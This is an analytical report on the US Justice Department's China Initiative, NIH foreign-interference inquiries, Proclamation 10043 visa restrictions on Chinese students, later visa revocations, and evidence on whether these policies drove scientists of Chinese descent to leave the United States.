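# The China Initiative, US visa restrictions and the departure of Chinese scientists

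## Chinese scientists in America and the China Initiative

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage and other threats that the department linked to China. It ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It targeted hackers, companies and intelligence officers, but became best known for its cases against university scientists, most of them of Chinese descent, who were accused of not declaring posts or funding in China.

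American science relies heavily on people from China. Chinese citizens earned about 17% of the science doctorates that US universities awarded in 2020, and most of them stay in the country. The usual measure is the stay rate, the share of foreign recipients of US doctorates who are still in the country some years later. For Chinese scientists who graduated in the early 2000s, it was above 90%. By 2023 it had fallen to about 83%.

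China's government has long tried to persuade some of these people to return, or at least to spend some of their working time on research for China. Its talent programmes, the best known of which is Thousand Talents, pay researchers abroad to work in or with China. According to the Justice Department's *The China Initiative* (2020), a review of the initiative's second year, recruits generally sign contracts that oblige them to produce research, publish it in the Chinese sponsor's name, let the sponsor claim intellectual property in it and recruit others. In return they may get high pay, a title and a custom-built laboratory. The department acknowledged that joining is not in itself a crime. Mervis (2023) writes in *Pall of Suspicion* that American universities had for decades praised their Chinese-born staff for working with colleagues in China.

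The legal trouble arose over disclosure. Applicants for federal research grants must list their other support so that the agency can judge whether they have time for the project and whether someone else already pays for it. The rules differed between agencies and grew stricter over time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund biomedical research, issued reminders and clarifications from 2018 and began requiring senior researchers to certify their lists in 2021, the NIH official Valdez told Congress in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference* (2025). A presidential memorandum of January 2021 ordered all agencies to standardise their policies. Many of the omissions that prosecutors charged date from before these changes.

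### From a tip to an indictment

The Initiative created no new crime. It set priorities for prosecutors and the FBI, and the Justice Department's National Security Division led it. The department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021) lists ten goals, most of which concern trade secrets, foreign investment, supply chains and covert lobbying. One goal, which brought university scientists into the programme, was to develop a strategy on "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China co-opts into passing on technology.

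A case against an academic could begin with a tip or with an audit, in which grant staff compared an application with the applicant's published papers and found a Chinese post or grant that the application had left out. The agency then wrote to the university, which made its own inquiry. The FBI might already be involved. The Intercept (2021), citing a presentation by the NIH's Michael Lauer, reported that the FBI had played a part in nearly a third of the NIH's investigations by June 2020. If agents found evidence of deceit, a federal prosecutor could file charges or take the case to a grand jury. Scientists often lost their jobs first. Daniel Olmos, a defence lawyer who had advised up to ten Chinese-born academics, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling*, that almost all of them had lost their posts or been pressured to leave.

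Prosecutors seldom charged these scientists with spying. Economic espionage requires the theft of a trade secret and an intent to benefit a foreign government, and university research is usually published in journals. Adam Hickey, a senior official in the National Security Division, conceded in the Justice Department's 2020 review that the research "may not always be protected as a trade secret". An undisclosed tie is much easier to prove. The federal false-statements law covers lies in any matter within the jurisdiction of the executive branch, and the evidence is mostly documents such as employment contracts, bank records and incomplete forms. Prosecutors often added wire fraud charges, arguing that a scientist who hid a Chinese post had obtained a grant or a salary by deception.

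Critics saw charges other than espionage as a fallback for investigations that had found no spying. Gorski and Toomey (2021) argued that prosecutors had "regularly resorted" to such charges on weak or plainly wrong theories, and had done so since before the Initiative. Their example was Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist whom the government wrongly accused of wire fraud in 2015.

The case of Guan Lei, a visiting computer scientist at UCLA, fits their description, although it involved a charge of visa fraud rather than hiding a grant. FBI agents followed Guan for days and ran DNA tests on a hard drive from a dumpster, the Los Angeles Times reported. They suspected Guan of stealing for the Chinese military but could not prove it. Prosecutors instead charged Guan with lying about military ties and destroying evidence, and Guan spent more than eight months in jail. In July 2021, they dropped the case along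 with four similar ones. By then, FBI analysts had written that affiliation with the military's civilian service was an unreliable sign of deception and an even weaker sign of technology transfer.

### How the prosecutions ended

By September 2021 the Initiative had produced 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, according to Justice Department figures given to the Los Angeles Times. The government had not presented evidence of economic espionage or of stolen trade secrets or intellectual property in any of those four cases. Outside the universities, the department had brought 16 prosecutions for economic espionage and trade-secret theft, with four convictions or guilty pleas. Some of those defendants were still awaiting trial or beyond the reach of US courts, which made the department's record in these cases look worse than it was.

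In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database of Initiative cases, in which nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists* reports that Asian American groups cited the figure as evidence that the programme singled out an ethnic group. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, puts the number of individual defendants at 148. The percentage is hard to interpret because it covers everyone charged, including hackers and intelligence officers in China, and because China's talent programmes recruit heavily among scientists of Chinese descent. Showing bias would require knowing how often the FBI pursued similar failures to disclose posts in other countries.

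The research-integrity cases, which concerned hidden posts or funding, ended in very different ways. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to making false statements and was sentenced to 37 months in prison and ordered to repay the NIH more than $3.4 million. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about Thousand Talents and of tax offences. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a first trial ended without a verdict. Thomas (2022) reported in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* that two more cases closed in September 2022. Zhengdong Cheng of Texas A&M University admitted making false statements to NASA in a deal that dropped fraud and conspiracy charges, and accepted a sentence of the 13 months already served. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern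 Illinois University, received a year's probation and a $600 fine for failing to report a Chinese bank account on tax returns. The jury had acquitted Xiao of lying to the National Science Foundation (NSF).

### Gang Chen and Franklin Tao

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and a naturalised US citizen, was the Initiative's most prominent academic target after Lieber. FBI agents arrested him on 14 January 2021. The Justice Department's *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud* lists two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement on a tax return. Prosecutors mainly alleged that Chen had won an Energy Department grant without disclosing several Chinese appointments, including membership of at least two talent programmes. They also alleged that he had received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013,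 including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen.

MIT paid for Chen's defence, and nearly 200 colleagues signed a letter of support within about a week of the arrest, The Wire China reported. The application form weakened the case. Chen had applied in 2017, but according to WORLD the Energy Department did not change the form to require such disclosures until 2020. Prosecutors dropped every charge on 20 January 2022. Rachael Rollins, the US attorney in Boston, said in *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* (2022) that new information about the "materiality" of the alleged omissions meant her office could no longer prove its case.

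Materiality also decided the case of Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but only after five years. The case began as an espionage investigation. A visiting scholar, angry over an authorship dispute, demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". When Tao ignored the demand, the scholar accused him to the FBI, first anonymously and then under other people's names. Agents found no espionage, but they did find that Tao had been negotiating a second full-time professorship.

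In *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, the appeal court judge Moritz (2024) set out facts that reflect poorly on Tao. In 2017 he applied to Fuzhou University for a Changjiang professorship, a prestigious post under a Chinese education ministry talent programme. While considering the offer, he asked a Kansas colleague how to split an appointment between two universities, but said the other university was German. He recruited students for a laboratory in Fuzhou and obtained a semester free of teaching. In September 2018 he filed Kansas's annual form on outside commitments and left the disclosure section blank. The government never produced a signed contract with Fuzhou.

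Prosecutors brought ten charges and dropped two before trial. In March 2022 they called more than 30 witnesses over almost two weeks, and the jury convicted on four counts and acquitted on four. The trial judge then threw out the three fraud convictions because the government had not proved a scheme to take money or property from the university or the agencies. The one remaining conviction, for a false statement, concerned the blank form. The sentence was time served and two years of supervised release.

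On 11 July 2024 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, reversed that conviction as well and ordered an acquittal. A false statement is material if it could influence a decision of the body it concerns, and the court found no decision that the Energy Department or the NSF had been trying to make. Kansas had sent its last proposals for Tao's research in 2017, the agencies had funded both before Tao filed the form, and the university applied for nothing afterwards. One judge dissented and would have upheld the conviction because the form held the type of information that agencies want when they award grants. The majority assumed that Tao's statement was false, but on its reading of the law he could have deceived his employer without committing a federal crime.

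### The NIH inquiries

Far more scientists lost their jobs because of NIH inquiries than went to prison. From late 2018, the NIH emailed about 100 institutions asking them to investigate named staff, most often over an undisclosed affiliation in China. The inquiries were held in private and were not part of the Initiative, though the FBI supplied some of the names. Mervis reported that 103 of the 246 scientists named had lost their jobs by March 2023.

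The NIH's own count has since grown. Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, record allegations against 721 scientists up to June 2026. In most instances the NIH closed the file without contacting anyone. It wrote to institutions in 273 cases, and these ended as follows:

| Outcome | Cases | Share of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one serious violation | 236 | 86.4% |
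| No violation found | 10 | 3.7% |
| Dismissal or resignation | 122 | 44.7% |
| Kept the job but barred from NIH grants | 57 | 20.9% |

Only three of the scientists were convicted of crimes. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 cases, and 202 of the scientists described themselves as Asian.

The high rate of violations suggests that the NIH had grounds for concern, since most of these scientists had left something out of their disclosures. But a "serious violation" means an undisclosed grant, talent award, patent or financial interest, and a scientist could commit one without passing any secret to China or neglecting the American project. The penalty also depended a good deal on the employer. The university holds the grant, so it usually answers the allegation. People told auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, that universities may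 put their relationship with the funder ahead of the employee's defence.

GAO's *Research Security* (2026) also tested the NIH's records for discrimination. Asian researchers faced more allegations than any other group, but GAO found no statistically significant difference by race in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation. This is some evidence that the NIH judged its cases evenly, but it leaves open whether cases were opened evenly, since the data cannot show how many other scientists made omissions that nobody looked for. In August 2024 the NIH's director issued a statement of support for Asian researchers. The agency acknowledged a "difficult climate" for them but did not apologise, according to NextShark's *NIH acknowledges ‘difficult climate’ for Asian scientists created by China Initiative*.

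### The defence of the programme, and why it ended

Defenders of the Initiative point to real thefts. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron and paid a $60 million fine. A jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of attempted economic espionage. Some thefts took place outside industry. Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who did research at a children's hospital in Ohio, admitted conspiring to steal work on childhood diseases and sell it in China. They received 30 and 33 months in prison, and Razdan (2026) reported in *‘Lack of moral character’* that they also lost their US citizenship in 2026. The largest case, against the telecoms company Huawei, took the longest. In 2020 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and the Justice Department's *Chinese Tech Giant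 Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) announced guilty verdicts in November 2026 on trade-secret theft and other crimes.

The second argument is the FBI's caseload. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours, and in April 2021 he told Congress of about 2,000 open economic-espionage cases tied to the Chinese government. These figures show how worried the FBI was, but they are counts of investigations, not thefts. The FBI also investigated Tao for espionage, on the basis of accusations by someone with a grudge.

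Deterrence is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. The Justice Department said that a large number of researchers with undeclared military ties left the country after FBI interviews in the summer of 2020 and the closure of China's consulate in Houston. Allegations at the NIH fell sharply starting in 2020. Universities' own reports made up just over a tenth of cases in the early years and now make up more than half, which Valdez attributes to better awareness of the rules. Fear of prosecution probably helped, but disclosure forms also became clearer in the same years and may have brought about much of the improvement, with less harm.

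Even some people who took the threat seriously thought the academic cases were a poor use of investigators' and prosecutors' time. Mark Cohen, a former intellectual-property attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, complained to the Los Angeles Times that the FBI and prosecutors were not pursuing "cases with the biggest bite".

On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutors' work, and he did not concede that they had been biased. But he said that grouping the cases under one label had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Scientists had also warned that the grant-fraud prosecutions were creating a chilling atmosphere for research. The department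 replaced the Initiative with a strategy against hostile states in general, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

For scientists, the change meant that the National Security Division would supervise academic cases itself. It would weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, and the connection to national or economic security, before choosing between criminal charges and civil or administrative remedies. Voluntarily correcting earlier disclosures would count in a researcher's favour. The change did not stop cases already under way. Tao went on trial a month after the speech, and the division's lawyers were still defending the last conviction in 2024.

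### Enforcement since 2025

Scrutiny of researchers with ties to China has risen again under the second Trump administration, alongside new visa restrictions. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reported that the lawyer Robert Fisher said in June 2026 that the country had entered "an era of China Initiative 2.0". A former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, Fisher described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations, most of which had not led to charges, with searches of homes and stops at the border. His account reflects one defence lawyer's practice and is difficult to check without a public count of investigations.

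The methods seem to have changed. Samson (2026) reported in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* that Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, said the authorities now prefer civil enforcement, which is less visible and, in Zhu's view, more effective. When prosecutors have brought charges, the conduct can be quite unlike an omission on a grant form. Officers arrested Youhuang Xiang, a biologist at Indiana University, at a Chicago airport in November 2025 on accusations of smuggling E. coli samples and concealing Communist Party membership. Xiang spent four months in detention and pleaded guilty in April 2026, and the government then deported him to China.

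The funding agencies have made the disclosure regime permanent. Senior researchers on NIH grants must now certify that they do not take part in any "malign" foreign talent programme, a category Congress created in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It covers programmes with sponsors in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that reward researchers for actions such as handing over intellectual property without permission. The act also forbids agencies to discriminate by race or national origin when enforcing it. GAO examined the five largest research funders and found that none had assessed whether its safeguards against discrimination worked. Four of the five did not collect usable data on the race of the researchers they reviewed.

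Congress has also considered reviving the Initiative by name. Lawmakers included the revival in a spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year but took it out after 82 civil rights organisations objected, according to Samson.

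## Visa refusals and revocations for Chinese students and researchers

Visa rules apply only to Chinese nationals, whereas prosecutors could charge scientists of Chinese descent whatever their citizenship. But the visa rules affect many more people, and the government can apply them without proving anything in court. President Trump issued the central rule, *Proclamation 10043* (2020), on 29 May 2020, suspending the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. The Biden administration kept the order, which lasts until a president ends it.

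### Who falls under Proclamation 10043

The order covers Chinese citizens who want to study or do research in the United States on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors and many visiting researchers). It exempts people coming for a bachelor's degree, permanent residents, and the spouses of US citizens or permanent residents.

Consular officers apply two tests, and the University of Southern California told its students that the ban applies only if both are met (USC 2020). The first is whether the applicant has a tie to a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian bodies and the armed forces. Current funding from such an entity counts as a tie, as does working, studying or doing research there, now or at any time in the past. A bachelor's degree finished there ten years ago therefore meets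 the first test, whatever the graduate has done since. The second test is the field of study. The order exempts fields whose information "would not contribute" to military-civil fusion, and the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security decide which fields those are.

Military-civil fusion is hard to apply as a test because US agencies define it differently. The proclamation defines it as acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to China's military. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this with other official definitions. The Defense Department's definition is mostly about integrating civilian and military industry inside China. The State Department has described a policy of making any technology in China available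 to the regime, which could implicate almost any Chinese university.

The government has not published a list of the institutions or fields the proclamation covers. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought it unlikely to publish one, because China could then find ways around it, and they noted that vague terms let officers adapt as Chinese tactics change. But without a list, applicants cannot tell in advance whether they are covered, and outsiders cannot check the government's choices for mistakes. The proclamation gives the Secretary of State "sole discretion" to identify who is covered and creates no right that an applicant could enforce in court.

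The known refusals tend to involve graduates of certain universities. CSET's researchers listed 11 as the most likely targets. Seven are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", nominally civilian universities under China's industry ministry with old ties to the arms industry. All 11 are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The World (2021) reported refusals of graduates from several of the 11, including Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, described a refusal sheet with the handwritten explanation "because of attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology".

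### Students already in the United States

A visa allows someone to travel to the US border and ask for entry. Students already in the country can stay after their visa expires as long as they keep up their studies, so the proclamation may not affect them until they go home for a visit. If their visa has expired by then, they need a new one to return, and the consular officer applies the same two tests as for a first-time applicant. A doctoral student with a first degree from one of the 11 universities who goes to Beijing for a family funeral could be refused a visa and be unable to return to finish the doctorate.

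Even a valid visa does not guarantee re-entry. The order applies to people "seeking entry" as well as to visa applicants, as the University of Massachusetts warned its students (UMass, 2020). According to The World, the Chinese government complained in August 2021 that three students with visas had been turned back at Houston airport after photographs of military training were found on their phones.

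The proclamation also told the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of people already in the United States who met its criteria. Revoking a visa while its holder is in the country may make that person deportable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*.

### How many people it stopped

CSET's researchers estimated that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. They started with the 11 universities' employment reports, which implied that about 2,850 of their 2019 graduates went straight to further study in the United States. They added an allowance for people the reports would not include, such as those who had worked for a few years first or had ties to a military-linked company. The top of the range is based on little more than judgement, and the researchers called the whole estimate low-confidence. They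 had too little data to estimate how many visiting researchers the proclamation would block.

Officials tended to compare such numbers with the roughly 370,000 Chinese students then in the country, which made the share about 1%. The CSET team instead compared them with the approximately 18,700 Chinese students who began graduate courses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) each year. On that basis, the proclamation would block between 16% and 27% of them.

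The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020 in a one-off action. For refusals, the main source is the department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, an annual table that counts refused applications by legal ground. The table listed refusals under Proclamation 10043 separately in fiscal year 2020, and The PIE News, which covers international education, relayed the equivalent figure for 2021. By 2022 the table gave only a combined total for all presidential entry bans.

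| Fiscal year (to September) | What the count covers | Temporary visas refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Proclamation 10043 | 107 | State Department |
| 2021 | Proclamation 10043 | 1,964 | The PIE News |
| 2022 | All presidential entry bans | 1,764 | State Department |
| 2023 | All presidential entry bans | 1,209 | State Department |
| 2024 | All presidential entry bans | 1,102 | State Department |

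If the department now counts refusals under the proclamation in the general line, the last three figures are upper limits.

Much of the gap between the estimate and these counts comes from different definitions. CSET's researchers counted as "blocked" anyone who would have applied but for the proclamation, and they thought that many of those affected, perhaps most, would never apply. People who never apply do not appear in refusal counts. The pandemic explains some of the rest. Student visa processing in China did not resume until early May 2021, according to Boston University's *What Does the Chinese Entry Ban Mean for Me?*, so most of the 1,964 refusals probably fell within about five months. Scaling that figure up to a full year would be a mistake, though, because those months included the summer rush and a backlog from 2020.

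The lower numbers since then could mean that graduates of the 11 universities have learned not to apply, that fewer Chinese students want to study in the US, or that officers have become more lenient. Recorded refusals have been one or two thousand a year at most, and the higher CSET figure depends on a deterrent effect that nobody has measured directly.

### Rubio's announcement

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened much broader visa revocations, as Ma and Binkley (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Marco Rubio says State Department will start to ‘aggressively’ revoke visas*. The targets included students with "connections" to the Chinese Communist Party and students in "critical fields", according to George Washington University's notice *Student Visa Policy Updates from the U.S. Department of State*.

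Rubio did not define "critical fields" or a "connection" to the Chinese Communist Party. "Critical fields" might mean a few military technologies or all of STEM. The party has about 100 million members, and a "connection" to it could be a student's own membership, a parent's, or a state scholarship. Because the announcement used the word "including", it could also apply to Chinese students in neither group. Read as broadly as possible, it gave all of the roughly 266,000 Chinese students then in the country, including undergraduates, reason to worry, though that number was never a target for revocations.

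Three months later President Trump said that the United States would admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as it had. Neither this promise nor the administration's earlier threat of mass revocation came with rules that students could use to work out how they would be affected.

The government has since revoked many visas. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) cites an August 2025 CNN report of 6,000 revoked student visas. VI Consortium's *Student Visas, Criminal Convictions and Country Bans Drive Sharp Rise* (2025) put the total for all visa types at about 85,000 by early December 2025. *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (Greene, 2026) reported that the total had passed 175,000 by August 2026, and CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026) reported that it had passed 300,000 by 20 October.

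These totals cover all nationalities, and the State Department attributed most of the 175,000 to criminal activity. They do not show how many Chinese students lost visas, or how many did so because of party ties or their field of study. So there is no good evidence that the department carried out Rubio's threat on a large scale, though it may have done so in part without announcing it.

### Fewer visas and fewer students

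Caixin's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026) reported that the United States issued 40,034 F-1 visas, the main type for students, to Chinese citizens from May to August 2025. That was 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024.

Rubio's threat to Chinese students coincided with other changes that could also have reduced visa numbers. In late May the State Department told embassies to stop scheduling student visa interviews while it prepared new social media checks. When the checks began in June, officers had to put every otherwise eligible applicant on hold and examine their "entire online presence", according to CUPA-HR (2025), an association of university personnel staff. *US F-1 Student Visas to India, China Drop Sharply in 2025* (ANI, 2026) reported that visas for Indian students, whom Rubio had not threatened, were 60% below the average of earlier years in those months, compared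 with 46% for Chinese students. Policies that applied to everyone must therefore have caused much of the decline. Cecilia Esterline, an analyst at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the Daily Herald that nobody could yet separate the effect of policy on visa numbers from that of falling demand.

Enrolment has declined more slowly, because most students enrolled in any given year arrived in an earlier one. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) reports that the Institute of International Education counted 254,458 Chinese students in 2025/26, 4% fewer than a year before. The total includes 61,545 recent graduates in temporary work.

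The number of Chinese students in the United States fell for the sixth time in a row, to almost 32% below the 2019/20 peak of about 372,500, according to *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Undergraduates, whom the proclamation exempts, account for more than 60% of the decline. Their number has halved, while the number of graduate students has fallen by 17%, from about 137,000 to 114,000.

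The proclamation could still explain a fair part of the decline in graduate students. If it blocks 4,000 students a year, three-quarters of them heading for two-year master's courses and the rest for doctorates of five or six years, enrolment would be about 11,500 lower after several years, or half of the decline. This figure is closer to a maximum than a best guess, because it assumes that CSET's estimate is right and that no other Chinese students took the empty places.

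The decline has continued this academic year, although the available figures again cover all nationalities. The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reported that a survey of 809 institutions found 15% fewer new international students in autumn 2026. Arrivals on student visas that August were 28% lower than two years earlier, according to Huxiu's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026).

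### The security case for the limits

The argument for Proclamation 10043 is that some graduate students collect technology for China's military, and that those with military ties are the easiest for Beijing to recruit or pressure. Many graduates of the Seven Sons go on to work for state arms companies or the armed forces. Screening applicants at the consulate also spares the government having to prove intent and materiality in court years later.

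Some cases support the worry. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, cites two that prosecutors announced in January 2020. They accused Ye Yanqing of hiding an officer's rank in the Chinese military while studying at Boston University. Zheng Zaosong, a cancer researcher caught leaving Boston with vials of biological material, served about 87 days and was ordered out of the country. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, goes further than the proclamation. ANI reported that the centre wants fewer Chinese students for security reasons, though it accepts that not all of them mean harm.

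The rule's weak point is that it uses a university's name as a proxy for risk. The PIE News (2021) reported that the National Foundation for American Policy criticized the rule for not assessing the individual student. FBI analysts had doubted that even affiliation with the military's civilian service meant much, and a degree from a university with military ties is a weaker link than that.

If the government refused visas to 4,000 doctoral students, 83% of whom would have stayed in the United States, the country would lose about 3,300 long-term researchers to keep about 700 others from taking American training elsewhere, a ratio of nearly five to one. Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a national roundtable on science and security, made a similar argument to Congress, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). She pointed to the high stay rates of Chinese graduates and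 said that the benefits of welcoming them outweighed the risks.

The actual loss is probably smaller. If three-quarters of the 4,000 people blocked want master's degrees, as CSET estimated, only 1,000 are doctoral students, of whom about 830 would have stayed and 170 would have left. The 83% stay rate does not cover master's students. It also varies between groups, and could well be lower for graduates of universities that supply staff to China's arms industry. American departments can also give some of the places to other applicants.

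A more basic problem is that the example counts leaving as the harm. One student can live in the United States for decades and pass on secrets, while another can go home and teach undergraduates. The security risk depends on how often serious leaks happen and how bad they are. If one in a thousand of the 4,000 would have caused a serious leak, the policy prevents four leaks and loses about 830 long-term researchers for each. That loss might be justified to protect a weapon design, but it would be absurd to accept it to protect results that were about to appear in a journal.

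A more precise test would improve the trade-off whatever the true rate is. Zwetsloot and colleagues pointed out that some laboratories at universities outside their list of 11 are known to do military work, while many students may choose the Seven Sons simply because they are elite universities. Screening by laboratory or department could catch some applicants from those laboratories and admit more of those students, but consular officers would need far more detailed information about Chinese research than the name of an applicant's university.

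## How many scientists left, and whether the policies caused it

The number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States each year had been rising for years before the China Initiative began, while China spent heavily on its universities and laboratories. The number was higher after the Initiative began, and critics attribute the increase to it. Judging the effect of the prosecutions and visa rules requires an estimate of how many scientists would have left anyway.

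### Counting departures from papers

Researchers usually track scientists through the addresses on their papers. Xie, Lin and colleagues produced the best-known count this way in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). They searched a database of more than 200 million papers for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames. They counted an author as having left if the author's first paper had a US address and a later one had only foreign addresses. They dated the departure to the year of the first paper after the last one with a US address. Many people publish their first paper as students, so the count includes both professors who gave up tenure and young researchers who came for a doctorate and then went home.

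Surnames are an imperfect guide to ancestry. The list includes people whose families have been American for generations and misses women who changed their names when they married. The method also leaves out the large group of scientists who published in China before moving to America. Physics World described a study of Elsevier's journal database that looked only at those scientists and found more than 4,500 returning from the United States in 2017, about five times as many as Xie's team found moving to China that year.

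Papers also lag behind moves. Someone who moved in early 2018 might not publish from the new address until 2019, and would then seem to have left after the Initiative began. The data exclude students who never came, and they lose track of scientists who stop publishing, perhaps because they join a company. Some scientists held posts in both countries. If they stopped listing the American post once dual appointments became risky, they count as departures even if they were already living in China.

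### The 75% increase

Xie's team found 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI). The share of those leaving who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

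The brief also reports that departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began, which has become the most quoted figure in the debate. Chemistry World quotes the paper as reporting a departure rate 75% higher "in the last three years", meaning 2019 to 2021. When a number grows steadily, its average in the last few years is well above its earlier average, so an increase like this doesn't necessarily show a sharp break. Going from 900 to 2,621 departures in eleven years takes growth of about 10% a year. If departures had grown at that rate throughout, the average for 2019–2021 would have been 74% above the average for 2010–2018, and the total would have been about 19,500, close to the number the team found. So if the paper's base is 2010–2018, the 75% increase is almost exactly what steady growth would have produced.

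Xie and colleagues' 2022 preprint of the paper gives more detail, but only on moves to China. It uses an index in which the 2005–2010 average equals 1. By 2018 the index had reached 4 to 5 for junior scholars and 3 to 4 for experienced ones (defined as those with at least 25 publications). In 2021 it was 5 to 6 for both groups, except in the life sciences. If the earlier rise had continued in a straight line, the index would have reached roughly 5.5 for junior scholars and 4 for experienced ones by 2021. By this rough test, only the experienced scholars' departures rose above the earlier trend.

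The preprint's yearly counts do not separate the two groups, but they can be compared with two simple forecasts. One adds the same number of people each year as in 2010–2018, and the other keeps the percentage growth rate from that period.

| Moves from the US to China | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | 2021 forecast, same yearly rise | 2021 forecast, same percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 241 | 278 |
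| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 516 | 611 |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 491 | 593 |
| All fields, including social science | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 1,322 | 1,577 |

The total for 2021 falls between the two forecasts. The totals for 2019 and 2020 were close to the straight-line forecast, so nearly all of the excess over it, about 170 people, comes from 2021. This could be a delayed effect of the Initiative, since scientists need time to find a job, move and publish. It could also be partly an artefact of where the data end, since anyone who published only from a Chinese address in 2021 is counted as having left, even if they used an American address again in 2022.

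The NIH inquiries mostly involved life scientists, yet the number who moved to China did not exceed either forecast. Chemistry World reports that more than 1,000 life scientists left the US in 2021, more than in any other field, so probably many of them went to countries other than China.

The trend test cannot rule out a larger effect. Fast growth tends to slow as numbers get bigger, and the pandemic made it hard to move to China in 2020 and 2021. One scientist said their family would already have left for good if COVID-19 had not cut off travel. Without the Initiative, departures might therefore have dropped below the old trend. But this is a guess, and the affiliation data do not justify attributing the whole 75% to the Initiative.

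### What scientists told surveys

Surveys give more direct evidence that the investigations frightened people. Xie and colleagues designed one for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and analysed answers given by 1,304 faculty of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States (51% felt unsafe and 21% were unsure), and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held a federal grant, 45% wanted to avoid applying for another.

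Most of the respondents who were avoiding grants said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. That fear was reasonable after the research-integrity cases. By discouraging grant applications, the Initiative could have harmed American research even if no scientists left the country. The team cites a 28% fall in applications by Asian Americans to the National Science Foundation between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% for all applicants, but most of that period came before the Initiative.

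The survey used a convenience sample. The forum asked its members and 11 professional and alumni associations to pass on the invitation. People who felt affected by the Initiative were more likely to answer, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. According to the paper itself, both biases would exaggerate the harm. The paper also reports that very few scientists have returned to China compared with the number in the United States, and that the vast majority prefer to stay.

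Two other surveys from 2021 found similar levels of fear. The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, conducted one of them with the University of Arizona and published it in *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021). The survey went to every scientist with a Chinese name at 83 universities and to a random sample of others. About 42% of the Chinese scientists who answered said that FBI investigations or the Initiative had affected their plans to stay. This question is more useful than asking whether someone has thought of leaving, because it specifies the cause. But only 6.8% of those invited took part.

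Many scientists consider leaving, but that doesn't mean they will. In a March 2025 *Nature* poll of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, about 75% said they were considering leaving, as the Japanese research institute RIETI notes in *China in Transition*. The poll was not limited to scientists of Chinese descent.

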